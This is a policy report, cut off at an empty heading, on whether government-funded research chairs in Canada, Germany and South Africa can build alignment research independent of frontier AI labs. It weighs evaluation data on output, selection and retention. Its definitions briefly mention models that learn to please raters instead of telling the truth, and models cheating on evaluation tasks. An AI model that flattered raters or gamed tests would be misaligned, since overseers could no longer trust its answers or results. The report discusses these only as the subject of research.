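# Can state-funded academic chairs build independent capacity for alignment research?

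## What is a state-funded research chair, and what would independent alignment capacity mean?

A research chair is a professorship with earmarked funding. A funder awards it to a named researcher, called the chairholder, or to a university for that researcher. Governments pay for chairs to build expertise in fields they care about. Canada spends up to C$311 million a year on its main scheme, the Canada Research Chairs, according to *Government of Canada invests over $168 million in Canada’s research ecosystem* (2026). That report comes from the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, which runs chair schemes for the country's three federal research funding agencies.

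Most of the people who can test the strongest AI models work for the companies that build them. When a company announces that its new model refuses to help with a cyberattack or does not mislead its users, outsiders have little evidence with which to check the claim, because the company trained the model, ran the tests and chose what to publish. Government institutes do some of this checking. Professors could also do it, since they have students, tenure and a habit of publishing, and a government could try to create more of them in this field by paying for chairs.

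Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. For example, developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which can teach a model to please the raters instead of telling them the truth. An alignment researcher would want to know when that happens, why, and which changes in training prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and funds alignment research, thinks today's methods of training and controlling AI systems will probably not be good enough for future ones.

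Model evaluation is testing an AI model for abilities, dangerous behaviour or failures. An evaluator might have a model try to break into a simulated company network and record how far it gets, or give it a task on which it could cheat and count how often it does. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models.

Professors can do much alignment research without anyone's permission, such as theory or work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and study. Checking a frontier lab's claims about its own strongest model is harder, because the company decides who may use that model and on what conditions. Independent capacity therefore means having the people, money, equipment and access to choose research questions and publish the answers without a frontier lab's consent. A professor lacks this capacity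 if an access agreement lets the company veto publication, or if they have no computers to do the research.

### How a chair works, from nomination to the last payment

Universities normally nominate researchers for chairs. In the Canada Research Chairs Program, each university's allotment of chairs increases with the grant money its researchers won from the three federal agencies over the previous three years, according to the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *2026 Enhancements and program updates to the Canada Research Chairs Program*. The university chooses each chair's subject, provided it fits the university's strategic research plan, so a minister who wanted twenty chairs in alignment would have to change the rules.

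Other schemes give governments more influence over what chairholders study. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs recruit established researchers with much larger awards, and universities must show that a nominee's work would advance one of the government's priority areas. Germany used its Humboldt Professorship, an award for recruiting leading researchers from abroad, to fund up to 30 extra professorships in artificial intelligence by 2024, as the Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for Artificial Intelligence coming* (2019) set out. The regular professorships, up to ten a year, stayed open to every discipline.

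Academics do most of the selecting. At least three experts in the nominee's field review each nomination for a Canada Research Chair, and some nominations also go to an interdisciplinary committee, according to the Canada Research Chairs Program's *Nominate a Chair*. They judge the nominee, the proposed research, the university's environment and commitment, and the fit with the university's plan. For Excellence Chairs, outside experts write assessments, a multidisciplinary board ranks the applications, and a committee of agency presidents and two deputy ministers ratifies the list, according to the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program's *2026 Canada Excellence Research Chairs Competition*. In Germany, a committee selects Humboldt Professors by two-thirds majority, and about one nomination in four has succeeded, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Humboldt Professorship*.

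Neither the Canada Research Chairs criteria nor the Humboldt criteria include independence from companies. Company money may help a Canadian nominee, because nominations there must list what other funders have committed to the chair. The Canada Research Chairs Program's *Instructions for submitting nominations and renewals on the Convergence platform* gives industry as one example of such a funder.

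In the federal Canadian schemes, a university may spend chair funding on the chairholder's salary, on the wages of students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, or on a replacement to teach the chairholder's courses, according to the administration guide of the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat. Spending C$200,000 on a team adds perhaps two or three people to the lab. If the university instead puts the money towards the salary of a professor it already employs, it mainly saves itself a salary, and the research benefits only from what the university does with the savings.

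Chair funding is weak on equipment because universities may normally use it only for items costing less than C$7,000. For anything more expensive, they apply to a separate body, the Canada Foundation for Innovation. A single specialised AI processor can cost more than C$7,000. The guide lists computers as an eligible expense where the research requires them, but it is not clear that a rack of AI processors would count as a computer and be exempt from the limit.

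Chairholders may generally depart from the research they proposed. However, the award and the equipment belong to the university, and a chairholder who moves cannot take the chair with them. The university can then nominate someone else for a vacant Canada Research Chair, but not for an Excellence Chair.

Canada Research Chairs have two tiers, Tier 1 for established leaders and Tier 2 for emerging researchers, and a university may renew either once. Since the Secretariat changed the timetable in 2026, universities may nominate people all year round and must request a renewal at least six months before the term ends. A university that misses this deadline may nominate the same person for a new chair, if that person is still eligible, but cannot renew that one. Excellence Chairs end after one term.

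Matching funds are money that a university must add to the state's award. Excellence Chairs used to bring up to C$10 million over seven years, and the university had to match every dollar. The programme dropped that requirement in its 2022 competition and now asks universities for a plan to sustain the work, with contributions from their own budgets or from partners, including companies. The Humboldt Foundation sets no fixed ratio either, but it expects a substantial contribution and treats its size as a sign of how seriously the university takes the nomination.

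The schemes differ most in what happens when the funding ends. Canadian instalments depend on yearly appropriations by Parliament, so a chair can in principle lose money even during its term. When a Canada Research Chair ends, the university has six months to settle outstanding bills, during which it may not charge the chairholder's salary to the award. For Excellence Chairs it has up to a year, and it should already have a plan for keeping the chairholder. Germany has the strictest rule, requiring the university to guarantee from the beginning that the professor will have a tenured leadership post once the sponsorship ends, usually at W3, the top professorial grade. If the nominee would retire within twelve years of the start, the university must explain how the work will continue.

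These guarantees protect the professor much better than the team. Postdoctoral researchers and engineers paid from the chair's funding need another source of wages when that funding runs out. This probably matters more for model evaluation, which takes a good deal of engineering, than for a field where one scholar can carry on alone.

### The terms in 2026

Canada has two further schemes relevant to artificial intelligence. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs date from 2017 and are the centrepiece of the national AI strategy. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, administers them with federal money, and each holder belongs to Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto, the three national AI institutes. The Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs of Canada are a newer, one-time scheme to recruit researchers from abroad, and artificial intelligence is among its priorities.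 Ottawa has named the first 64 of a planned 100 holders, at a cost of C$504 million over eight years, according to University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy*.

| Scheme | Value | Term | Afterwards | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Research Chairs, Tier 1 | C$200,000 a year | 7 years | One renewal | Existing staff and recruits |
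| Canada Research Chairs, Tier 2 | C$100,000 a year, plus C$20,000 a year for research in the first term | 5 years | One renewal | Existing staff and recruits, normally within ten years of their first independent academic post |
| Canada Excellence Research Chairs | C$1 million or C$500,000 a year | 8 years | No renewal | People the nominating university does not already employ |
| Canada 150 Research Chairs (one-time, 2017) | C$1 million or C$350,000 a year | 7 years | No renewal | Researchers based abroad |
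| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | About C$570,000 per award on average in May 2026 | 5 years | Renewable | Recruits and researchers already in Canada |
| Humboldt Professorships | €3.5 million to €10 million in total | 7 years | University provides a tenured post | Researchers established abroad |
| Eddie Goldenberg Research Chairs | C$1 million or C$500,000 a year, with C$500,000 a year more for winners of major prizes | 8 years | Four more years at half value, after a review | Researchers based abroad |

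In May 2026, CIFAR and the government announced C$24 million for 42 AI chairs, 20 of them renewals (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). Over five years, that is about C$114,000 a year per chair, though individual awards may differ. An AI chair is worth roughly as much a year as a Tier 2 Canada Research Chair and about a ninth as much as the larger Excellence Chair. It helps pay for a professor and a few students but is not enough to fund a laboratory.

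Germany made the biggest change in 2026. A Humboldt Professorship used to bring €5 million for experimental researchers and €3.5 million for theorists. The foundation has doubled the maximum, extended the sponsorship to seven years and let universities spend a fifth of the award at their own discretion. In Canada, the May awards used up the rest of CIFAR's C$162.2 million for AI chairs, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*. Two weeks later the government announced it would raise the number of chairs from 143 to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. The Canada Research Chairs' award amounts did not change, although the Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs Program* (2016) had already found that the package for holders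 was shrinking, largely because the award had not grown.

### Four tests

Whether a chair on terms like these would give a country people who could check a frontier lab depends on whether the research agenda lasts, whether people stay, whether they are independent, and whether they can get what they need to do so.

A research agenda is a set of questions that a group pursues over years and passes on to its students. It lasts if the work continues after the funding ends, either in the chairholder's own group or among people who trained there. Counting the papers a chairholder publishes during the award doesn't show whether this happens. Even if the chairholder still works on the subject ten years later, the award may not be the reason, because universities nominate people who are already doing well, and some would have continued without it. Convincing evidence of the award's effect requires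 comparing winners with researchers who resembled them beforehand but didn't receive it. AI models also change so quickly that a group that tested the same kind of system for seven years would have lasted without being much use, so the group's ability to ask new questions has to last.

Retaining a researcher can mean keeping them in the country or keeping them independent of AI companies. Governments mostly want to attract researchers to the country and keep them there, but for checking companies, the employer matters more. A chairholder who leaves Toronto for a university in California can still check companies from outside, whereas one who joins a frontier lab's Toronto office cannot, even though Canada has retained them. An evaluation of a chair programme can therefore report good retention without showing whether the researchers stayed independent.

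Independence depends partly on employment. Holders of the federal Canadian chairs must work full time for their university, but that does not by itself rule out consulting or owning shares. In May 2026 CIFAR renewed the AI chair of David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who works on AI safety. As Hemmadi reported, it also renewed the chair of Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who had just helped to found a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI and that investors valued at US$4 billion from the outset. Both may be excellent appointments, but only Duvenaud's looks much like an outside check on the industry.

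The terms of an award can also push researchers towards companies. According to the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, the holder of a Goldenberg chair must show sustained partnerships with industry, government, academic or not-for-profit organisations, and evidence of commercial, policy or practical impact, to win the four-year extension. A professor who spends eight years finding faults in companies' models could meet that condition through government partners. The professor would then depend on the government, which is awkward if its policy or a company it favours deserves criticism. Funders can set rules about affiliation, though, and Canada already has one. Its agencies will not fund work that advances a sensitive technology if the researchers have ties to foreign military or state security laboratories that could threaten national security. None of these schemes has an equivalent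 rule for ties to frontier labs.

Beyond a salary and good students, checking a lab mainly requires compute (the computing power needed to train, run and test AI models), engineers, access to the model, and terms that leave the researcher free to publish. A chair supplies some of the money for this, but it cannot supply the access, which only the company can grant. A tenured professor with no industry ties and a generous award may therefore still have only open-weight models to test.

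The tests also conflict, because an arrangement that improves retention and access can weaken the independence that the chair was created to provide. A university that lets a professor work two days a week at a frontier lab has a better chance of keeping that professor, who may also get to work on models that no outsider sees. But this dual affiliation gives the professor a second employer with an interest in the results.

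## Do chairs make research better, or do they go to researchers who are already productive?

Current and former Canada Research Chairs make up about 4 per cent of academic researchers in Canada and about 20 per cent of its most highly cited ones, according to the Government of Canada's 2016 programme evaluation. The same would be true if the chairs had no effect and universities nominated their best researchers.

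Separating the effect of a chair from its holder's existing productivity is a selection problem, because nobody can observe what the holder would have done without the chair. Evaluators have to compare winners with people who resembled them beforehand, and the less alike the two groups were, the less reliable the estimate is.

The Government of Canada reported in 2023 that chairholders succeeded in 79 per cent of their applications for certain natural science and engineering grants, against 69 per cent for researchers who had never held a chair. Most chairholders believed the award had helped them win federal money, and it may have. But the report compared them with everyone else who applied, so the ten-point gap may just mean that chairholders were already stronger applicants.

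Canadian evidence from comparisons with more similar researchers suggests that chairs go mainly to people who were already publishing more than their colleagues, and that a chair may then add about one paper a year. There is no sign that a chair gets their papers cited more.

### The 2023 programme evaluation

The most detailed evidence comes from the Government of Canada's 2023 evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs, which covers April 2015 to March 2022. Evaluation staff from two federal funding agencies carried it out with Prairie Research Associates, a consulting firm. One of the agencies, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, also manages the chairs, so the funder was partly evaluating its own programme.

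The evaluators interviewed 45 people, including 16 programme managers and committee members and eight unsuccessful nominees, and held another 113 interviews in case studies of ten institutions. They also surveyed chairholders, and 92 per cent of the 1,096 who replied said that the award had improved the quality of their research. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were judging an award they had accepted, only 36.6 per cent of those surveyed replied, and there was no comparison group.

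The bibliometric study, which counted papers and citations, is more informative. The academic publisher Elsevier, which did the study under contract, matched 2,117 chairholders nominated by universities between 2009 and 2018 with 2,117 researchers who did not hold a chair. It matched them on the number and citation impact of their papers, their country of origin, career stage and discipline, and the size and region of their university. Elsevier also followed 119 unsuccessful nominees. Very few of them were nominated for Tier 1, so it reported results only for the emerging researchers at Tier 2.

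These two comparison groups have different weaknesses. The matched researchers had similar publication records, but universities also choose nominees for reasons a publication record does not show, such as an exciting unpublished result or a job offer from abroad. The unsuccessful nominees had at least impressed their own university, but they published much less than the winners even before nomination, and the reviewers presumably had reasons for turning them down.

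### How much did output rise?

The study gives the average number of papers per researcher per year, before and during the award:

| Group | Before | During | Gain in papers | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chairholders | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 57 |
| Matched control group | 4.6 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 24 |
| Tier 2 chairholders | 3.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 80 |
| Unsuccessful Tier 2 nominees | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 82 |

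Chairholders gained 2.8 papers a year, but their controls gained 1.1 without a chair, so only the difference of 1.7 could be due to the award. This method, called difference in differences, removes any fixed gap between the groups by subtracting each group's own starting point. The 1.7 is the effect of the award if both groups' output would have grown equally without it.

"Equally" could mean by the same number of papers or by the same percentage, but the difference hardly matters with the matched control group. If chairholders' output had grown by 24 per cent, like that of their controls, they would have published about 6.1 papers a year. They published 7.7, or 1.6 more.

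The comparison with unsuccessful nominees gives different results for absolute and proportional growth. Tier 2 chairholders increased their output by 2.8 papers a year and unsuccessful nominees by 1.8, which gives an effect of 1.0. But the unsuccessful nominees started from a much lower level and grew slightly faster in proportion, by 82 per cent. At that rate, the chairholders would have reached 6.4 papers a year. They published 6.3, so the chair added nothing by this measure.

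It isn't obvious whether to measure growth in output as a percentage or as a number of papers. Percentages make sense if a young researcher's output grows in something like proportion to the size of the group, which it probably does, since students write papers and papers help win the grants that pay for more students. But a Tier 2 chair provides the same C$100,000 a year however prolific the holder is, and if this buys a fixed amount of time and help, counting papers makes more sense. Percentages also make gains look large for anyone who starts low, because going from one paper a year to two doubles their output.

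The year-by-year figures help a little. This table gives the Tier 2 averages for selected years:

| Group | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | 1st year of award | 5th year of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 chairholders | 2.74 | 3.71 | 4.28 | 5.64 | 6.80 |
| Matched control group | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.48 | 4.30 | 4.83 |
| Unsuccessful nominees | 1.69 | 2.37 | 2.85 | 3.27 | 4.37 |

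Five years before the award, future chairholders and their controls published the same amount. Chairholders were ahead by 0.2 papers two years before the award and by 0.8 in the last year before it, when the chair could not yet have paid for anything. The gap reached 2.0 papers by the fifth year of the award, so 40 per cent of it was there before the award began. Universities seem to nominate people whose output is just starting to rise quickly, and matching on past publications doesn't fully capture this.

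One way to allow for this is to measure gains from the last year before the award instead of from the average of the years before. By a simple average of the yearly figures, Tier 2 chairholders published 2.1 more papers a year over the first five years of the award than in that last year. The unsuccessful nominees and the controls each published 1.1 more, so the difference is about one paper a year. Chairholders' output grew by 48 per cent, the unsuccessful nominees' by 38 and the controls' by 31. This is probably the fairest reading of the data, though a single year is a noisy baseline. If some nominees happened to have a good year just before the award, their output would have fallen back without the chair, and the true effect would be larger.

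For Tier 1 chairholders, most of the change came in the first year. They published 7.9 papers in the year before the award and 9.7 in the first year of the chair, while their controls went from 7.4 to 7.7. Research usually takes more than a year to be published, so many of the extra papers must report work that was under way before the chair began. Some may be drafts that people finished once they had less teaching to do. The gap widened again after the seventh year, from 2.7 papers to 4.7 by the tenth. But a Tier 1 term lasts seven years, so the later figures cover only people whose chairs had been renewed, and universities are more likely to renew those who are doing well.

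The evaluators wrote in their findings that the bibliometric results suggest the award contributes to higher publication rates, but in their conclusions they wrote that it does contribute. According to their appendix, the purpose of the exercise was "not to determine causality or attribution".

### Where would the extra papers come from?

Universities spend most of a Canada Research Chair's money on the chairholder's salary, and only about 21 per cent on research costs such as students and equipment. Tier 1 chairholders reported an average of about C$1.3 million from sources other than the chair and its equipment funding, and Tier 2 chairholders about C$418,000. If a chairholder publishes more, those other grants could be the reason.

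Chairs give their holders time for research, and 90 per cent of chairholders said in their annual reports that this time was protected. If colleagues take over their teaching, though, the colleagues' research could suffer, and the comparisons do not count this. When the 2016 evaluators asked institutions whether the chairs had hurt other staff by concentrating resources, 8 per cent agreed and 70 per cent disagreed. Administrators gave these answers, and the colleagues might have answered differently.

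The title of chairholder may also matter in itself. In *Tenth-Year Evaluation of the Canada Research Chairs Program*, Picard-Aitken, Foster and colleagues (2010) found that chairholders published more and were cited more often than three comparison groups, but thought the programme could explain only part of the difference. They suggested that it worked mainly indirectly, by helping universities attract and keep good researchers and by giving those researchers recognition. If so, a chair could benefit a country by bringing someone there, even if that person would have published as much elsewhere.

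Mirnezami and Beaudry (2016), in *The effect of holding a research chair on scientists' productivity*, tried to separate the effect of holding a chair from the effect of its funding, using funding and publication records for more than 7,600 university scientists in Quebec from 2000 onwards. Across the whole sample, holders of a Canada Research Chair published about 28 per cent more articles a year than non-holders, after allowing for age, gender, funding, field and university. When 293 chairholders were paired with the non-holders most similar to them in gender, field and funding, the advantage fell to about 14 per cent. Holders of chairs from industry or the federal granting councils published about 11 per cent more articles before matching, but this advantage disappeared after matching. The percentages are approximate because the study used the logarithm of the number of articles plus one,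 which kept years without an article in the data.

The remaining 14 per cent could be the effect of the title, which might bring better students and more collaborators. But Mirnezami and Beaudry did not match people on how much they had published before, so some of it is probably also selection. On the other hand, if the title helps chairholders win grants, comparing people with equal funding understates the chair's effect. The chairs programme helped to fund the study, but the work was done independently of the government's evaluators, and its results also point to a modest gain that shrinks when the people compared are more alike.

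### A harsher test in South Africa

South Africa launched a comparable scheme, the South African Research Chairs Initiative, in 2006 and has awarded 275 chairs, according to the University of Cape Town (2024). Support can last up to 15 years. The scheme makes a good second case because its funder, the National Research Foundation, also runs a separate system in which peers rate individual researchers, with A as the top grade. Evaluators can use these ratings to form a comparison group that does not depend on who applied for a chair or on paper counts alone.

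*Does Massive Research Funding Work?*, a policy brief from the network Economic Research Southern Africa (ERSA), describes the results for 80 chairholders, who each received $150,000 to $300,000 a year. The researchers compared the chairholders' performance from 2009 to 2012 with that of two groups. The first was highly rated researchers without a chair. The second had propensity scores similar to the chairholders', meaning that their publication records suggested they were about as likely to receive a chair.

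On average, the chairholders did no better than two groups of researchers without chairs, those with A ratings and those with the strongest earlier records, although the chairholders had at least 15 times as much funding. Chairholders with strong records before the award improved more than comparable researchers, but those with weak records did worse than the comparison groups.

In South Africa, the selection problem was partly that chairs went to less established researchers. More than half of the chairholders had ratings that indicated no international recognition, and researchers with the weakest publication records were the most likely to get a chair. ERSA treats this as a failure of peer selection. It may be, but a funder that wants to start something new might reasonably pick people with short records. In a young field like alignment research, many of the best candidates will have short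 records.

A-rated researchers are also a demanding comparison group for the average chairholder. If many chairholders started well behind them, keeping pace would have been an achievement. The finding that chairholders with weak records fell behind even similar researchers is more informative.

The journal version of the study, *Does massive funding support of researchers work?* (Fedderke and Goldschmidt, 2015), reported that large awards were associated with a moderate rise in performance, which depended strongly on the quality of the researcher. This finding is milder than the policy brief's but compatible with it, since an effect that exists only for the stronger half can disappear in the average. The study also covered only four years, which is less than one full chair term, and a group built from nothing in 2008 would have had little time to publish.

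Chairs therefore raise output modestly at best in both South Africa and Canada. Canada's raw figures look so good because its reviewers mostly picked researchers who were already ahead, which South Africa's reviewers often did not do.

ERSA also found that, even for the most productive chairholders, an additional publication cost 22 times as much as for comparable researchers without the funding, and an additional citation cost 32 times as much. ERSA concluded that money should follow past performance and that smaller awards to more people might achieve more overall. These conclusions are in tension, because spreading money widely means giving some of it to weaker researchers. A government that mainly wants papers would probably do best with small grants. But a researcher who can test a frontier model may need a single large grant, and the cost per paper is a poor guide to whether that grant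 is worthwhile.

The returns also varied by field. The South African researchers found consistent gains in the biological, medical and physical sciences, weak gains in chemistry and engineering, and none in business, economics and the social sciences, including the humanities. These averages may therefore not hold for alignment research, which is partly engineering and partly closer to experimental science.

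### Better research, or more of it?

The Canadian study found no positive effect on citations. The citation impact of chairholders' papers was lower during the award than before it, and it fell by more than the control group's, though it stayed far above the world average. The 2016 programme evaluation had also found a fall, of about 8 per cent, while the impact of unsuccessful nominees did not change.

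The 2016 evaluators offered two explanations and tested neither. One was reversion to the mean, since people chosen after an unusually successful spell often return to their normal level, with or without an award. The other was dilution, where people who publish more papers add some that are less important. Reversion to the mean can't easily explain the 2023 result on its own, because the study matched the controls on citation impact, so they should have fallen back about as far. Dilution seems more likely. It would not mean that the money did harm, because the Government of Canada's 2016 measure was an average per paper. A group that publishes 50 per cent more papers, each with 8 per cent fewer citations, still collects 38 per cent more citations in total.

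The 2023 study also looked for the chairholders' work in policy documents, patents and social media, but the differences from the control group were too small to show a clear benefit. Unsuccessful nominees were cited more often in patents than chairholders, and the evaluators did not know why. It can take years for a paper to be cited in policy documents and patents, so some of these results may change.

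Paper counts are also biased because they partly measure the size of a professor's group. A chairholder with eight students will appear on more papers than one with three. To check for this, Mirnezami and Beaudry credited each author of a four-author paper with a quarter of a paper, and their results held. They also warned that articles capture only part of what professors do. The industrial chairs that seemed to add nothing may have led to patents or applied work.

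This could matter a lot in alignment research. Suppose a professor builds a test of whether chatbots mislead their users, and the first paper about it is widely cited. Then companies change their models, some of the questions leak into training data, and the professor spends three years rewriting the test to keep it working. Other researchers and a government institute might use the test every month, but the professor's publication record would hardly show this work. Publication records also tend to miss the work of maintaining software.

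An outsider who spends a year checking a company's safety claim and finds that it holds up has done something valuable, but journals and citing authors usually prefer surprising results. A chair programme that judged its alignment professors by papers and citations would discourage them from doing this kind of checking.

None of the bibliometric comparisons shows whether a chair changes what researchers work on, which is probably what a government would most want from chairs in alignment. The closest evidence is the Government of Canada's 2023 survey, in which 83 per cent of chairholders said the award had a positive effect on the direction of their research. The survey does not show how many of them took up a new subject rather than making more progress on their existing one.

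## Do chairs start research agendas that outlast the money?

A chair can raise a professor's output for a few years without having any lasting effect. For a subject to last at a university, a researcher has to take it up, colleagues and students have to join, and someone has to keep paying after the award runs out. Chairs seem to be effective at bringing people together, but it is much less clear that they change what researchers study. The first holders of Canada's largest chairs have finished their terms, so their groups should show whether the work survives the end of the money, but the published evidence goes no further than what the holders planned to do next.

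### Moving researchers to a new subject

Getting scientists to change subjects takes a lot of money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. The NIH runs open competitions, where scientists propose their own subjects, and also issues calls for work on subjects it has chosen. A scientist deciding whether to answer a call weighs the money against how far the subject is from their own work and how much competition they expect. Myers modelled these choices to estimate how much more money it takes to attract scientists whose work is further from the subject.

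Changing what a scientist works on takes a lot of money. In Myers's 2018 working paper, whose abstract appeared in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a move of that size qualitatively small. A Tier 1 Canada Research Chair brings less than a fifth of that $1 million, so on these figures it would hardly shift an average biomedical scientist's work.

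The figure may be too high for alignment research. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, new instruments and staff trained to use them, whereas a machine learning professor can start on an open-weight model with the lab's existing skills. This is a guess about relative costs, and both professors would still give up a reputation in their old subject.

In the working paper, Myers found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. In the published version, Myers concluded that the extra cost of targeted calls may be more than offset, because more productive scientists applied for them.

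Chair programmes mostly choose people who already work on the subject, so the holders don't have to switch topics. All the early holders of Canada Excellence Research Chairs came from abroad with established reputations. Recruiting from abroad gives the country a new line of research without immediately adding to the amount done worldwide. If Toronto recruits an alignment professor from Berkeley, Canada gains an alignment researcher and the United States loses one. The total grows only if the professor trains people who would otherwise have done something else, or if Berkeley fills the vacancy with another alignment researcher.

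Long, flexible funding can also change what people study. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, employs selected scientists at their own universities and lets them choose their projects. Its appointments were renewable and, in the 1990s, lasted five years. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI scientists with similarly accomplished researchers with NIH project grants, which had shorter review cycles and aims fixed in advance. The study tracked the work of 73 HHMI life scientists, appointed from 1993 to 1995, through 2006, according to a blog post, Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009).

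HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so the economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists before their appointment, then compared how much each group changed. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least successful work from before the appointment, and their papers' keywords moved further from their earlier subjects. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, they should have had more successes without more failures, so these scientists seem to have taken more risks. But HHMI's funding was also generous, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of freedom from that of a larger budget.

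Chairs resemble HHMI appointments in that they fund a person for years, and Canadian chairholders may generally depart from the research they proposed. A government that requires chairholders to work on alignment may have to pay something like Myers's price, but if it leaves them free, they may move to other subjects. The obvious compromise is to appoint someone who already wants to work on alignment and let them direct their own research. The government would then be paying to expand an existing agenda, which is cheaper than starting one.

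Chairholders' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a chair changed their work. In the Government of Canada's 2023 survey of Canada Research Chairs, 74 per cent said the award had increased their participation in multidisciplinary collaborations. But when the evaluators examined the mix of fields in chairholders' publications, they found no measurable effect overall. The mix narrowed slightly during the award, and unsuccessful nominees did slightly better on most measures of it. The mix of fields is the study's closest measure of whether chairholders took up new subjects, though a wider mix does not necessarily mean a new subject.

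The programme's design may be part of the reason. Each chair belongs to one of three federal funding agencies, which cover health, natural sciences and engineering, and social sciences and humanities. Some people told the evaluators that interdisciplinary nominees had to adjust their plans to favour one discipline. A researcher who combines machine learning with psychology to study how models mislead people could have the same trouble.

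### Forming a group around the subject

A well-known recruit can change a department mainly through the people hired afterwards. In *How Stars Matter* (2017), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl tracked how evolutionary biology departments changed when a star scientist arrived. Existing staff did not become more productive overall, because output rose among colleagues in related areas but fell among those in unrelated areas. Most of the benefit came from better subsequent recruits, and it was largest at mid-ranked institutions. This suggests a chair in a respectable but unremarkable department could do more for a subject than one in a department that already attracts good people. It also suggests a chair will have little effect if the university has no other posts to fill.

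Some universities may use a chair to create such posts. The award can pay the chairholder's salary, so a university could spend the money it saves on a second researcher in the same area. People involved in the Canada Research Chairs described this to the Government of Canada's evaluators in 2023. In the evaluators' case studies, a few university representatives and chairholders said it might happen in certain faculties, at the faculty's discretion, but other chairholders had seen no sign of it.

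In the same survey, 62 per cent of chairholders said their university had, or used to have, a research centre or cluster related to their work. Of those, 42 per cent, or about a quarter of all respondents, said their award had contributed to creating it. That is a respectable share if it is accurate, but it is hard to know what "contributed" means. Universities have to fit each chair to their strategic research plans, so they tend to put chairs where they are already building something. More than half of the universities also told the programme that chairs were very important as a catalyst for their existing teams, clusters or centres. We can't tell how many of the new centres would have opened anyway without also asking professors who had no chair.

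Publications faintly suggest the same thing. Chairholders' papers with colleagues at their own or other Canadian universities increased slightly more than those of the matched control group, while the control group's international collaborations grew more. The evaluators thought research clusters might explain this but had no evidence to confirm it.

Students seem to come more for the professor than for the chair. Chairholders supervised about eight students and postdoctoral researchers at a time, and 82 per cent said the position helped them attract more students and staff. But many of the students interviewed came because the researcher had a good reputation, and learned about the chair only while joining the group or afterwards. Only about 4 per cent of the programme's money pays for students, so chairholders have to find most of the students' wages elsewhere.

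An Excellence Chair, by contrast, was large enough to pay for a whole research group. More than 300 researchers and more than 800 students, postdoctoral researchers and technical staff worked with the first 18 chairholders, according to the programme's first evaluation (Canada Excellence Research Chairs, 2015). But 70 per cent of the senior researchers had been at the university before the chair began.

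These local professors may have changed direction to work with the newcomer, in which case the chair built a group without waiting for new posts. Or they may have continued their existing research and added their names to a well-funded project. The evaluators heard about new links between departments and, in some cases, sharper rivalry within them, but they did not measure how much the professors' own research had changed.

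### What the Excellence Chairs left behind

The second evaluation, SSHRC/NSERC's *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020), looked more closely at whether these groups would last, though the funder was again partly judging itself. The sample was very small, with 26 chairs remaining from the first two competitions after three holders left early. Eighteen of the 26 came from the first competition and had finished, or nearly finished, their seven years. The evaluators interviewed 51 people, studied nine chairs in detail and received 562 survey replies from current and former team members, a 37 per cent response rate.

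With so few chairholders, one very productive person can move an average. One of them alone wrote 10 per cent of the world's papers in their area. The evaluators compared the number of papers that the host universities published each year in the chairs' fields with the output of similar universities:

| Universities | Papers a year in the chair's field |
|---|---|
| Host universities | 92.1 |
| Host universities, leaving out the chairholders' papers | 81.3 |
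| Similar Canadian universities | 82.8 |
| Similar foreign universities | 81.0 |

Host universities published roughly 10 more papers a year than similar universities, but the whole lead disappears when papers carrying the chairholder's name are excluded. The lead also came from exceptional results in a few teams. Most team members probably put the chairholder on their papers, so excluding those papers removes much of the group's work as well as the chairholder's own. The figures therefore do not show that the groups were unproductive, but they give no evidence that the gains spread to colleagues who published without the chairholder. If the chairholder left and took the work along, the university's output would fall back to the level of similar universities.

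The chairholders' own output grew about as much as that of people with much smaller awards. It rose by 2.6 papers a year, from 11.6 to 14.2. Matched holders of Tier 1 Canada Research Chairs, who had about a seventh of the money, gained 2.4 if they had come from abroad and 2.3 if they had not. The evaluators pointed out that moving a laboratory to another country takes time and that some of the research was risky and slow. These are fair points, but the case for the larger award still has to rest on the group it builds and on whether that group survives.

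The teams grew, but mainly by adding students. Between 2013 and 2017 the median number of students and research staff rose from 26 to 37, while the median number of professors fell from 6 to 4. Chairholders disagreed about who counted as a team member, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The fall in professors is more worrying than the usual turnover of students, because professors are the ones who could carry on the subject if the chairholder left.

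Students can carry a chair's research agenda elsewhere. Of 129 employed former team members, 52 per cent worked in the chair's field and 45 per cent had left Canada. In their case studies, the evaluators found that about 90 per cent worked in the field, but that figure may be too high because chairholders had recommended some of the interviewees, and people tend to stay in touch with former students who do similar work. Graduates who leave are a loss to a government that wants expertise at home, but alignment research still benefits if they continue the agenda abroad, for example by testing models in London.

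### Intentions are not outcomes

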